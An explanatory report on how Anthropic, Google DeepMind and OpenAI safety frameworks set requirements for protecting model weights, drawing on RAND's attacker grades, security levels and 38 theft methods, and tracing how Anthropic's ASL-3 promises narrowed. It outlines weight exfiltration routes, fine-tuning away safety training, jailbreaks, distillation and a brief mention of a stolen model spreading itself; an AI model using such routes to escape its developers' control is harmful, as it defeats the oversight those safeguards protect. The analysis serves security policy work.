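# How AI companies' safety frameworks raised their requirements for protecting model weights

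## What are model weights, and what do safety frameworks promise about them?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, converts text into lists of numbers. Each layer of the model multiplies those lists by its own tables of weights and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training on trillions of words of text gradually adjusts them so that the model predicts the next word well. Later rounds of training adjust them again so that the model follows instructions and refuses certain requests.

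Training a model produces a file containing its weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The file is worth stealing because copying it costs far less than the computing that produced it, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the companies that build the most capable models, have each published a safety framework, a policy that requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. These safeguards include protecting the weights. The companies wrote these policies for themselves and revise them often, so their promises about weights differ considerably between versions.

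### What a thief gets

Most people use a model without access to its weights, by sending text to the company's servers and getting text back. The company applies most of its protections to that exchange. Anthropic (2026), on its page of policy updates, describes four layers that it was planning in October 2024: access controls that fit the safeguards to the customer, classifiers (smaller models) that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring of the traffic afterwards, and a procedure for finding and patching new attacks. Because Anthropic runs all four, someone who copies the weights out of the systems meant to hold them, which security specialists call exfiltration, can run the model on other computers without any of these protections. Anthropic could not monitor that use through its logs or stop it by closing an account.

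The training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is one protection that stays with the file when it is copied, because it is part of the weights themselves. But anyone who has the weights can undo it by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to bypass or remove, so a model whose weights are outside the company's control may be unable to pass its tests for resistance to misuse. For the same reason, the policy tells Anthropic's testers to assume that theft is possible, test versions of the model without its safety training, and leave some margin for improvements a thief might make in the months after a theft.

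A thief still needs a rack of expensive chips and people who know how to use them to run a frontier model, so a stolen copy is worth more to a government or a well-funded criminal group than to a lone amateur. But whoever has the file can pass it on, and the company cannot recall it.

Jailbreaking, unlike weight theft, uses a prompt or a series of prompts to get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The attacker still uses the model through the company's service, so the company can detect the jailbreak, patch it and ban the account. Weight security does not protect against jailbreaks, and someone who has stolen the weights has little need to jailbreak the model.

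Distillation is closer to theft and easier to confuse with it. A rival sends the model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains a second model on them. The second model imitates the first, usually imperfectly, and the rival never obtains the original weights. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was seeing more attempts at misuse, some by groups seeking to distill its models, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Stronger protection for the weights would not hinder these groups, because they use the model as customers. Monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns of use and limiting what each account can extract does hinder them.

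By trade secrets, AI companies mostly mean know-how about the design of the network, the preparation of the data and the settings of the training run. Someone who steals this know-how must still buy computing power and train a model, while someone who steals the weights can skip those steps but has not learned how to build the next model. The same employee may have access to both, and some defences cover both. Anthropic's plans of October 2024, for instance, would restrict staff access to training techniques as well as to weights.

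### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, publicly promised to protect model weights before any of them had a safety framework. In voluntary commitments made to the White House on 21 July 2023, they agreed to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased weights. In practice this meant treating the weights as core intellectual property and limiting access to staff who needed it for their jobs. The commitment did not specify which attackers the defences should stop or require stronger protection as models became more dangerous, so a company could meet it by making a reasonable investment in security.

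At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which repeated the promise about weights and added commitments that the 2023 text lacked. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without mitigation, to explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. They also agreed to publish protocols for meeting these commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the non-profit that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, reports that four more companies had signed and twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025.

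The Seoul commitments left each company to decide how strong its security had to be. The three companies considered here had already published frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind by only a few days. In a progress report for the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) cited its December 2023 framework as part of its work on frontier risk. Anthropic states in version 2.2 of its policy that the policy helps satisfy both the White House and the Seoul commitments.

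### How a threshold triggers a safeguard

A framework of this kind defines a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, and specifies a safeguard for it. It also sets out what the company will do if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguard is ready.

One example is CBRN-3, a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. A model reaches CBRN-3 when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic reasons that many more people could then do such damage, and that there is no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace. Reaching the threshold triggers two standards at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The ASL-3 Deployment Standard covers misuse of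 the model through Anthropic's service, and the ASL-3 Security Standard covers theft of the weights by non-state attackers.

Anthropic first screens a model roughly to decide whether to test it fully against the threshold. A model needs full testing if it is notably more capable than the last one that was fully tested, meaning that it has either four times the "Effective Compute" (a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms) or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. The testers then map out how an attacker might use the model, run experiments, try hard to draw out abilities that a casual user would miss, and informally forecast the next few months. If Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic may therefore upgrade its security without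 anyone having shown that the model helps a novice build a weapon.

If a model needs the ASL-3 Security Standard before Anthropic has finished implementing it, Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allows quicker or simpler interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights in an isolated network used for nothing else. If no interim measure is good enough, Anthropic will delete the weights. Until the standard is in place, it will not train models of comparable or greater capability, and it will pause training if a model in training becomes as capable as the one that needs protection.

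That remedy is severe as written, but how much it constrains the company depends on who decides whether an interim measure gives "the same level of assurance". Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make that decision. They share their plan with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance, but the policy does not require them to wait for either body's approval. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the stronger restrictions.

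Security is also needed earlier than deployment safeguards, because a thief can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, while the public can jailbreak the model only once it has access. Version 2.2 therefore lets training continue once the ASL-3 Security Standard is in place, even if the deployment safeguards are unfinished. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, called High and Critical. At High, it similarly requires security controls during development but safeguards against misuse only before release. At Critical, it requires both during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what would be sufficient at that level, so the entry for each Critical threshold requires the company to "halt further development" until it has.

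Weight security is among the most common elements of AI companies' safety frameworks. METR compared twelve frameworks and found it in eleven, every one except that of the South Korean company Naver. Only eight set conditions for halting development. Three companies, Amazon, Cohere and xAI, promised to secure weights without saying when they would halt development.

### Obligations, recommendations and plans

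It helps to sort the security statements in these documents into obligations, recommendations and plans, because they differ greatly in how binding they are and a summary can easily obscure this.

An obligation is something the company says it must or will do under stated conditions, so that failing to do it would breach the company's own policy. The link between CBRN-3 and the ASL-3 Security Standard is an example. Obligations can have exceptions. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

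When a company makes a recommendation, it names a level of protection that it considers appropriate but does not commit to reaching it. Google DeepMind's security levels, which derive from a scale by the research organisation RAND, are recommendations. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google raised the *recommended* level in the April 2026 version, although the headline refers to security itself. Google could fail to meet that level without breaking a commitment.

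A plan is a statement of what the company intends or hopes to do. In October 2024, Anthropic called its list of future ASL-3 controls "non-binding", so that list is a plan. Companies may still carry out their plans. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that is as good as all its outside bug-hunters combined. The company expressed only "moderate confidence" in the goal, but the document reports that it met the goal in October, almost three months early.

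A single page of a safety framework can contain both a forecast and an obligation. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic wrote that it *expected* its next threshold for weapons, CBRN-4, to need the ASL-4 Security Standard, a stronger standard against theft by states. A few lines later, it wrote that the same standard *is required* for its upper threshold on automated AI research. But Anthropic had not yet said what the ASL-4 standard consisted of, and planned to do so in a later update. A standard that a company names as required but leaves for a later version to define is a placeholder standard, and it is hard for outsiders to check whether a company has met an obligation of this kind.

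Even the firmest obligation here began as a company's promise to follow its own rules. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR excerpts, now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for frontier models. This does not necessarily make every sentence in the older policies enforceable. OpenAI wrote a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which carries over relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework. The company says its practices go beyond current legal requirements in some places.

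### The versions and their dates

The dates below for Anthropic's framework are when each version took effect, according to the company's own list. The dates for versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework come from *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), and the dates for the two versions before them come from Rijo.

| Company and framework | Version | Date |
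|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |
| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |
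| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | December 2023 |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 |

Version 3.3 was the newest on Anthropic's list at the start of July 2026, and no later one is confirmed. Google DeepMind's 3.1 was still current on 23 September 2026, according to Rijo. OpenAI's entry is the most likely to go out of date. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to reach a Critical threshold, for cybersecurity, but still linked to the framework of April 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3 by late November.

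## How do RAND's security levels match defences to attackers?

The scale behind Google DeepMind's recommended security levels comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The report sorts attackers into five grades, lists 38 methods they might use to steal a model's weights, and describes five matching grades of defence. Five of the six researchers who wrote it worked at RAND, and the other, Dan Lahav, worked at the security company Pattern Labs. RAND published an interim version in 2023 and announced the final one on 30 May 2024.

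By then at least one leading model had leaked permanently. Meta's language model appeared online in early 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4 in performance. The safety frameworks of the time often named the attackers that a dangerous model's security should stop, but they did not yet contain concrete plans for doing so. A security team, a regulator and an outside critic could each mean something different by "secure against criminals". RAND (2024) offered its levels as a common vocabulary for discussing security and as "a rough blueprint" for the frameworks.

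The authors considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not tampering with a model or misuse of it through the company's own service. They argue that weights are promising to defend because most people who use a model never need to read the file itself, so a company can give them an interface that makes copying hard. The file's size also helps, since moving terabytes of data is easier to notice than moving a short document. The network's design is harder to protect because an engineer can memorise it.

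### How the authors reached their estimates

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry and two specialised in insider threats. The other eighteen were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, including eight senior security staff. The estimates therefore rely heavily on people who had inside knowledge of these companies and some stake in how demanding the recommendations were.

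RAND first defined the grades of attacker, then collected methods of theft from the interviews and published literature. It kept each method for which it found evidence of successful use against a real system. It also kept some that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, including several attacks specific to AI, and a few that several experts said had been used in secret.

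Next, the experts estimated how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each method. The authors showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where the experts could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore the authors' judgement of where opinion centred, and readers cannot recalculate them from the experts' answers. The authors overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a group that had demonstrably carried it out.

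Finally, RAND sorted defensive measures into levels. It first placed each measure at the lowest level whose attackers have a realistic chance of using the attack method it defends against. It then adjusted the placements over several rounds of consultation, because some measures only work in combination and a good system needs a second defence for when the first one fails.

### Five grades of attacker

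RAND divides attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. Each category describes an operation of a certain size, and the names are only examples of who might run one.

| Grade | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
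| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
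| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups; many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

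The same attacker can appear in more than one row. A skilled criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks indiscriminately and as OC3 when it spends months on one company. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. "State attacker" can therefore refer to operations whose budgets differ a hundredfold.

The budgets also leave out what the attacker already has. An intelligence agency that starts an OC4 operation can use its existing hacking tools, legal cover and access to communications networks. Nevo and colleagues therefore warn against judging a system's security by what it would cost to build an attack from scratch.

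Insiders are a slightly awkward fit for OC3. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate, but may already have access to the systems the syndicate is trying to reach. RAND grouped the two because defending against them takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. A company must take both sets of measures to meet the SL3 benchmark, so a framework that covers attacks by criminal hackers but not by some employees commits the company to less than SL3. If a foreign government bribes an employee or gets its own agent hired, the operation belongs in OC4 or OC5, whose teams include specialists in recruiting people.

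### The five security levels

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the attacker category with the same number. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateur attempts, and an SL2 system can likely thwart most opportunistic efforts by professionals. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 covers most of the standard operations of leading states. The claim for SL5 is weaker. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states.

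A company that promises any of these levels could meet it and still have its weights stolen. A minority of ordinary state operations could steal the weights from an SL4 system, and SL4 is not designed to withstand a state that treats those weights as one of its highest priorities.

### Thirty-eight methods of theft

Nevo and colleagues sort 38 methods of theft, which they call attack vectors, into nine categories. Four categories, containing only 15 of the methods, cover what most people would recognise as hacking: running unauthorised code on a company's machines, compromising the credentials of people who have access, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a badly protected extra copy of the weights. Another category covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation, although that yields only an imitation of the model.

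The remaining categories are further removed from ordinary hacking. Non-trivial access to data or networks includes eavesdropping and reaching computers that have no outside connection. Physical attacks range from entering a building to a military takeover. Supply chain attacks go through the company's suppliers, and human intelligence means bribing or extorting the company's people or placing an agent among them.

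RAND gave each attack method a score from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. Bribing an employee scores 1 for an amateur (OC1) and a lone professional (OC2), 4 for a criminal syndicate (OC3) and an ordinary state operation (OC4), and 5 for a state's top-priority operation (OC5). Because the score first rises above 1 at OC3, RAND's rule puts defences against bribery at SL3, the first level at which it recommends a programme for detecting insider threats.

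These percentages apply to a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Where a grade includes very different attackers, as OC3 does, the percentage is for the attacker best at that method.

The authors give a 10 per cent chance of success a score of 1, which they describe as "likely infeasible", but repeated attempts also raise the odds. If ten independent operations each had that chance, at least one would succeed about 65 per cent of the time.

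Averaging the published scores within each category shows where states differ most from criminals.

| Category | Methods | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
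| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

Criminals are already good at compromising credentials, so even the most capable states are only slightly better at it. The largest gaps between OC3 and OC5 are in human intelligence, eavesdropping and similar ways of gaining access, and physical entry. A company preparing for attacks by states therefore needs guards, staff vetting and shielded rooms as well as better software.

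These are also some of the least certain scores. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about physical attacks, human intelligence, the supply chain and what states can do. Nevo and colleagues put the number of methods that only states could feasibly use at eight in one place and "about a dozen" in another, while their table implies nine.

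### What each level adds

RAND's researchers describe a benchmark for each level, an example system with the minimum security measures they think the level requires. The benchmarks cover a model during training, research, internal use and use by customers over the internet, and when it is on another organisation's computers. The measures are cumulative, so an SL3 system also has everything in SL1 and SL2.

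SL1 is ordinary good security practice. A company at this level uses a reputable cloud provider, requires a second proof of identity at login, gives staff only the access they need, and logs who accessed sensitive files. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy standard security products rather than build their own, which would be more likely to introduce new weaknesses than to fix old ones.

At SL2 the company does the same things more thoroughly and starts to protect the weights specifically. It keeps them on servers and off employees' own machines, encrypts them whenever they move, and tracks every copy. Most later measures depend on gathering the copies into a small number of monitored systems, because a company cannot guard a copy it has forgotten about. SL2 also adds outside security reviews and rewards for people who report flaws. It does not address insiders, whom RAND calls one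 of the biggest remaining risks.

SL3 assumes that the attacker may already be inside, or may know of a flaw that the company does not. The main response is to reduce the number of ways to attack. Fewer people have access to the weights, and those who do must work through software designed to prevent copying. Sensitive actions can require more than one person's approval. The company searches its premises for hidden devices and hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, with access to their design and code. It also checks its whole supply chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners". Two independent layers of security must stand between an attacker and the weights.

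The experts disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND thinks better interfaces ease the conflict, since a researcher who can run experiments but cannot copy the weights poses much less of a risk.

Against states, *Securing AI Model Weights* no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. SL4 therefore isolates weight storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it. At one megabyte per second, for example, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy out, which gives defenders time to notice. Some experts considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

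The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, another SL4 measure. Encryption usually protects a file in storage or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the file to use it. Confidential computing decrypts and processes the file inside a protected part of the hardware, so that other software on the machine and its administrators cannot read the data. The experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next strategic step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use.

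SL4 also includes measures beyond technology, such as periodically testing employees' integrity, vetting investors and putting leak prevention ahead of the company's other goals. The company tries to steal its own weights, by hand and with automated tools, and employs people who have dealt with intelligence agencies. The number of independent security layers rises to four.

At SL5 it rises to eight. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when used to serve customers, and even people with approved access cannot carry large amounts of data out of the room. Nobody enters without supervision. Software and hardware come from within the company or from an extremely reliable supplier, and protection must match what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets. If a problem on the isolated network interrupts the service, the company accepts the interruption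 rather than plugging in an outside device to fix it.

### How attainable are SL4 and SL5?

In 2024, RAND listed eight urgent priorities for AI companies, including centralising the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and starting insider threat programmes. It thought companies could achieve most of the eight within about a year if they prioritised them, and reported that frontier AI companies had not yet fully done so.

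The authors were far less hopeful about SL5, which they called "currently not possible". Customers use these models over the internet, and the authors knew of no way to protect a connected system from the most capable attackers with existing products and normal industry methods. Companies would first need to develop some of the missing technology, such as dedicated hardware that holds the weights and releases only the model's answers. The authors gave five years as an example of how long this could take, or until around 2029 if work began when the report came out. They also doubted that companies would do the work without being asked, and expected SL5 to require help from the national security community.

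The report's summary gives no separate timetable for SL4, but the authors do not describe it as impossible. They expect it to reduce productivity and convenience considerably more than SL3, and it may require companies to change how they set up data centres. They generally advise completing one level before spending heavily on the next, but say that a company that must climb several levels within a few years should start early on whatever takes longest. A framework that delays work on SL4 until a model becomes dangerous would go against the advice to start early.

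The experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop any attacker, which would make much of SL4 and SL5 expensive and unnecessary. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case a company could meet the entire SL5 benchmark and still lose its weights to a determined superpower. RAND took a position between these views, but had no experiment that could decide between them.

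### Meeting a benchmark and stopping an attacker

RAND defines each level by which attackers a system would probably stop. Its benchmarks are lists of measures that RAND thinks would roughly achieve this. A company that claims SL3 could mean that it has stopped or would stop a criminal syndicate, or that it has completed the SL3 list. People worried about theft care about the first claim, but only the second is easy to check.

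A company might protect its weights well with measures that RAND did not list, which RAND explicitly allows for. It might also put every listed measure in place and still be vulnerable because it left one forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. Excellent protection against hacking does not make up for weak protection against bribery, because the thief can choose the easier route. For these reasons, RAND does not present the benchmarks as a complete standard or a test of compliance. Irregular, the company that Lahav now heads, likewise calls them "preliminary" on its web page *Securing AI Model Weights*.

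The feasibility scores estimate how attackers would fare against a company at SL1. The table has no corresponding scores for a company at SL3 or SL4, so the claim that the SL4 benchmark would stop most OC4 operations rests on the experts' general judgement. A team hired to attack the system can provide better evidence, especially about attacks by criminals and insiders, but it is harder to see how such a team could reproduce the work of 1,000 specialists over years.

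Nevo and colleagues also give several reasons why their scores may be too low. They know mostly about attacks that someone discovered and made public, but many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Capable states probably also have methods that outside specialists have not thought of. Finally, the analysis mostly assumes that a foreign government is stealing in secret, so a company whose own government might seize the weights by force or legal power would have a harder task than the levels imply.

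RAND left companies and governments to decide which models need which security level, since that depends on how dangerous a model is and whether others already offer the same capabilities. In a safety framework, the capability thresholds have to determine which level a model needs.

### What RAND has changed since 2024

RAND made small corrections to the report in June 2024, adding acknowledgements and extending an appendix. Its main follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), applies the same approach to the know-how behind AI models. It keeps the definitions of OC1 to OC5 and SL1 to SL5, including the budgets and team sizes. It renames the original security levels, so that SL3 for weights becomes WSL3, to distinguish them from five new "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5. The new levels build on the old ones, and a company can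 aim for a different level for each, such as WSL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its research methods.

The new study drew on a workshop in May 2025 and on 20 experts, who rated methods of stealing know-how. It did not rescore the theft of weights, so the 2024 figures have not been replaced. However, Nevo and colleagues had marked seven of their 38 methods as liable to change very rapidly: all five AI-specific attacks, social engineering (deceiving employees) and password cracking. The attacker grades may also become outdated, because they are based on an operation's people and money. An attacker who can hand much of the work to capable AI systems could need fewer people and less money.

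Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a conclusion about the highest levels similar to the one from 2024. They expect that protecting know-how at ISL4 or ISL5 would reshape how a company works and might require government support. They advise companies that may need such protection to start planning now for the buildings, staff vetting and supply chains that take years to arrange. RAND has not turned its SL5 benchmark into a detailed standard for weights, though a separate 2026 document, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, uses the name and is an attempt at one.

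## How did Anthropic's ASL-3 security promise change from 2023 to 2025?

Anthropic first set a security requirement for dangerous models in September 2023, eight months before RAND published its final report, and revised it in October 2024 and May 2025. The requirement was called ASL-3 throughout and remained one step above ASL-2, the baseline for all of Anthropic's models until May 2025. Each revision narrowed the range of attackers that Anthropic promised to stop. The second revision took effect eight days before the company first applied ASL-3 to a model.

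### What Anthropic promised in September 2023

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before training any ASL-3 model, so that non-state attackers would be "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and states could not steal them "without significant expense". Anthropic did not put a figure on "significant expense", but a government that spent the $1 billion RAND allows for a top-priority operation could have taken the weights without Anthropic breaking its promise. Anthropic would have broken it if a state had stolen the weights cheaply, for example by sending a few deceptive emails.

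Anthropic counted hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies as "non-state attackers," but a footnote excluded about ten private groups with a state's resources or backing.

An appendix listed the measures Anthropic committed to, which it had worked out with the researchers behind RAND's unpublished report. It would keep the weights in centralised, restricted storage, and staff would work on them through managed interfaces instead of downloading them. Computers would run only approved software. The company would search its premises for signs of intrusion, set up decoys to catch attackers, and cap the number of queries that each set of login details could make. Some actions would need more than one person's approval, staff would know that the company monitored their use of the weights, and an in-house team would simulate attacks to test the defences against insiders. Anthropic described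 the appendix as a summary and promised a fuller list after RAND's report came out.

Anthropic worried about theft because, if a malicious or careless person stole an ASL-3 model and ran it, there would be "a significant risk of catastrophe via weaponized misuse". It also saw a smaller risk that later improvements would let the stolen model survive and spread by itself.

### What changed in October 2024

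In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced these promises with a single promise to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It listed these attackers: politically motivated hackers, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It again excluded the ten or so private groups with state-level resources. For the first time, it also excluded any state programme that specifically targets Anthropic, whether through a new sequence of hacking techniques or by compromising an insider.

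An untargeted state campaign might, for example, scan the internet for companies that have not fixed a known software flaw and break into the ones it finds. The promised protection against such campaigns arguably became stronger, since "highly protected" is a higher standard than making theft expensive. But Anthropic no longer promised any protection against a state that specifically targeted Claude's weights, whereas version 1.0 had at least promised to make theft expensive for such a state.

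Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. The weapons threshold concerns help for people with basic technical training, and a government with its own weapons scientists hardly needs that help. This argument is reasonable for a state's own use of the model, but it does not cover a state that steals the weights for some other purpose and then leaks them or passes them to a group that does need the help.

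The argument also relied on tests that Anthropic could not yet fully specify. The tests were supposed to show that a model fell well short of the ASL-4 thresholds, which Anthropic did not set out until version 2.1, in March 2025. This gap had no practical effect, because Anthropic did not judge any model to need ASL-3 in the meantime.

#### From listed measures to outcomes

Anthropic also replaced the appendix of ASL-3 measures with four criteria. The first two required it to work out who might steal the weights and how, and to bring its defences into line with industry security frameworks, covering access, the supply chain, monitoring and staffing. It also had to develop plans for audits, which it expected to include independent checks and test attacks by leading outside specialists. Finally, it had to document how a model would meet the standard when running on another company's computers.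 Anthropic said specifying outcomes would let it adapt its safeguards as its understanding improved.

There is a good case for replacing a list of required measures with an overall standard, since RAND did not regard even its own lists as a test of compliance. But outsiders can check a list more easily. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have broken a commitment if it had reached ASL-3 without decoys or a programme against insider threats. Under version 2.0, its defences as a whole had to leave it "highly protected", and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether they did.

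Anthropic kept most of its 2023 measures, often describing them in more detail, but changed them from commitments into non-binding plans. Alongside version 2.0, it published a security plan on its updates page with 17 groups of ASL-3 controls, and said that many were already in place. Under the plan, staff would lose permanent high-level access to the weights. They could get temporary access only by confirming a prompt on a hardware device, giving a reason and obtaining another employee's approval. The decoys would include fake model weights. The plan omits the 2023 cap on queries per login.

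The only number in the new criteria was Anthropic's expectation that the standard would require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Anthropic had already put its own share at around 8 per cent in May 2024, so the range did not commit it to increasing that share. Because the range was an expectation, a lower share would not automatically have meant failing to meet the standard.

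#### Distillation and the trigger for ASL-3

Anthropic also dropped its 2023 ASL-2 commitment to monitor for large-scale attempts to extract details of a model through prompts, such as distillation. It did so because models under ASL-2 had not reached potentially harmful thresholds, though it said distillation remained a concern for more capable models. This reasoning works for ASL-2, but the 2023 requirements were cumulative, so the monitoring would have applied at ASL-3 too. Anthropic did not name distillation in either of the new ASL-3 standards.

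Anthropic also changed the conditions that trigger ASL-3. Under version 1.0, a model needed ASL-3 security if it passed at least half of a set of tests for early signs of self-replication, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines. Each task would have taken an expert two to eight hours. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint because it had concluded that such abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for ASL-3. A model would reach the checkpoint when it could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. This would prompt more testing, and Anthropic would only aim to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard, or be close to meeting it, by that point.

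Anthropic replaced it with a threshold for AI research. A model reaches this threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. Both are much harder than the tasks in the 2023 tests, so a model could become considerably more autonomous before its autonomy triggered the security standard.

### The insider footnote of May 2025

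Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed the footnote attached to "internal employees" in the list of attackers in scope. Anthropic called this "a minor revision". On 22 May, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced that the company was going beyond ASL-2 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

In the old footnote, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the new one, it promised to mitigate "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The most important change is the word "or", because the old footnote excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, while the new one excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or compromised.

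Anthropic defined the new terms by access rather than skill. A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights", while a sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to them. A talented hacker in the sales department is therefore a basic insider if the job gives no access to these systems, and a junior engineer who can request temporary access is a sophisticated one.

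Anthropic did not define "systems that process model weights", so it is unclear which group most technical staff belong to. There may not be many sophisticated insiders if the phrase means a few tightly controlled servers, but they could include much of the research staff if it means any system on which a researcher can run experiments on a model's internals. An engineer who is entitled to request access but has not yet done so also fits both definitions, although Anthropic presumably meant to count that person as a sophisticated insider.

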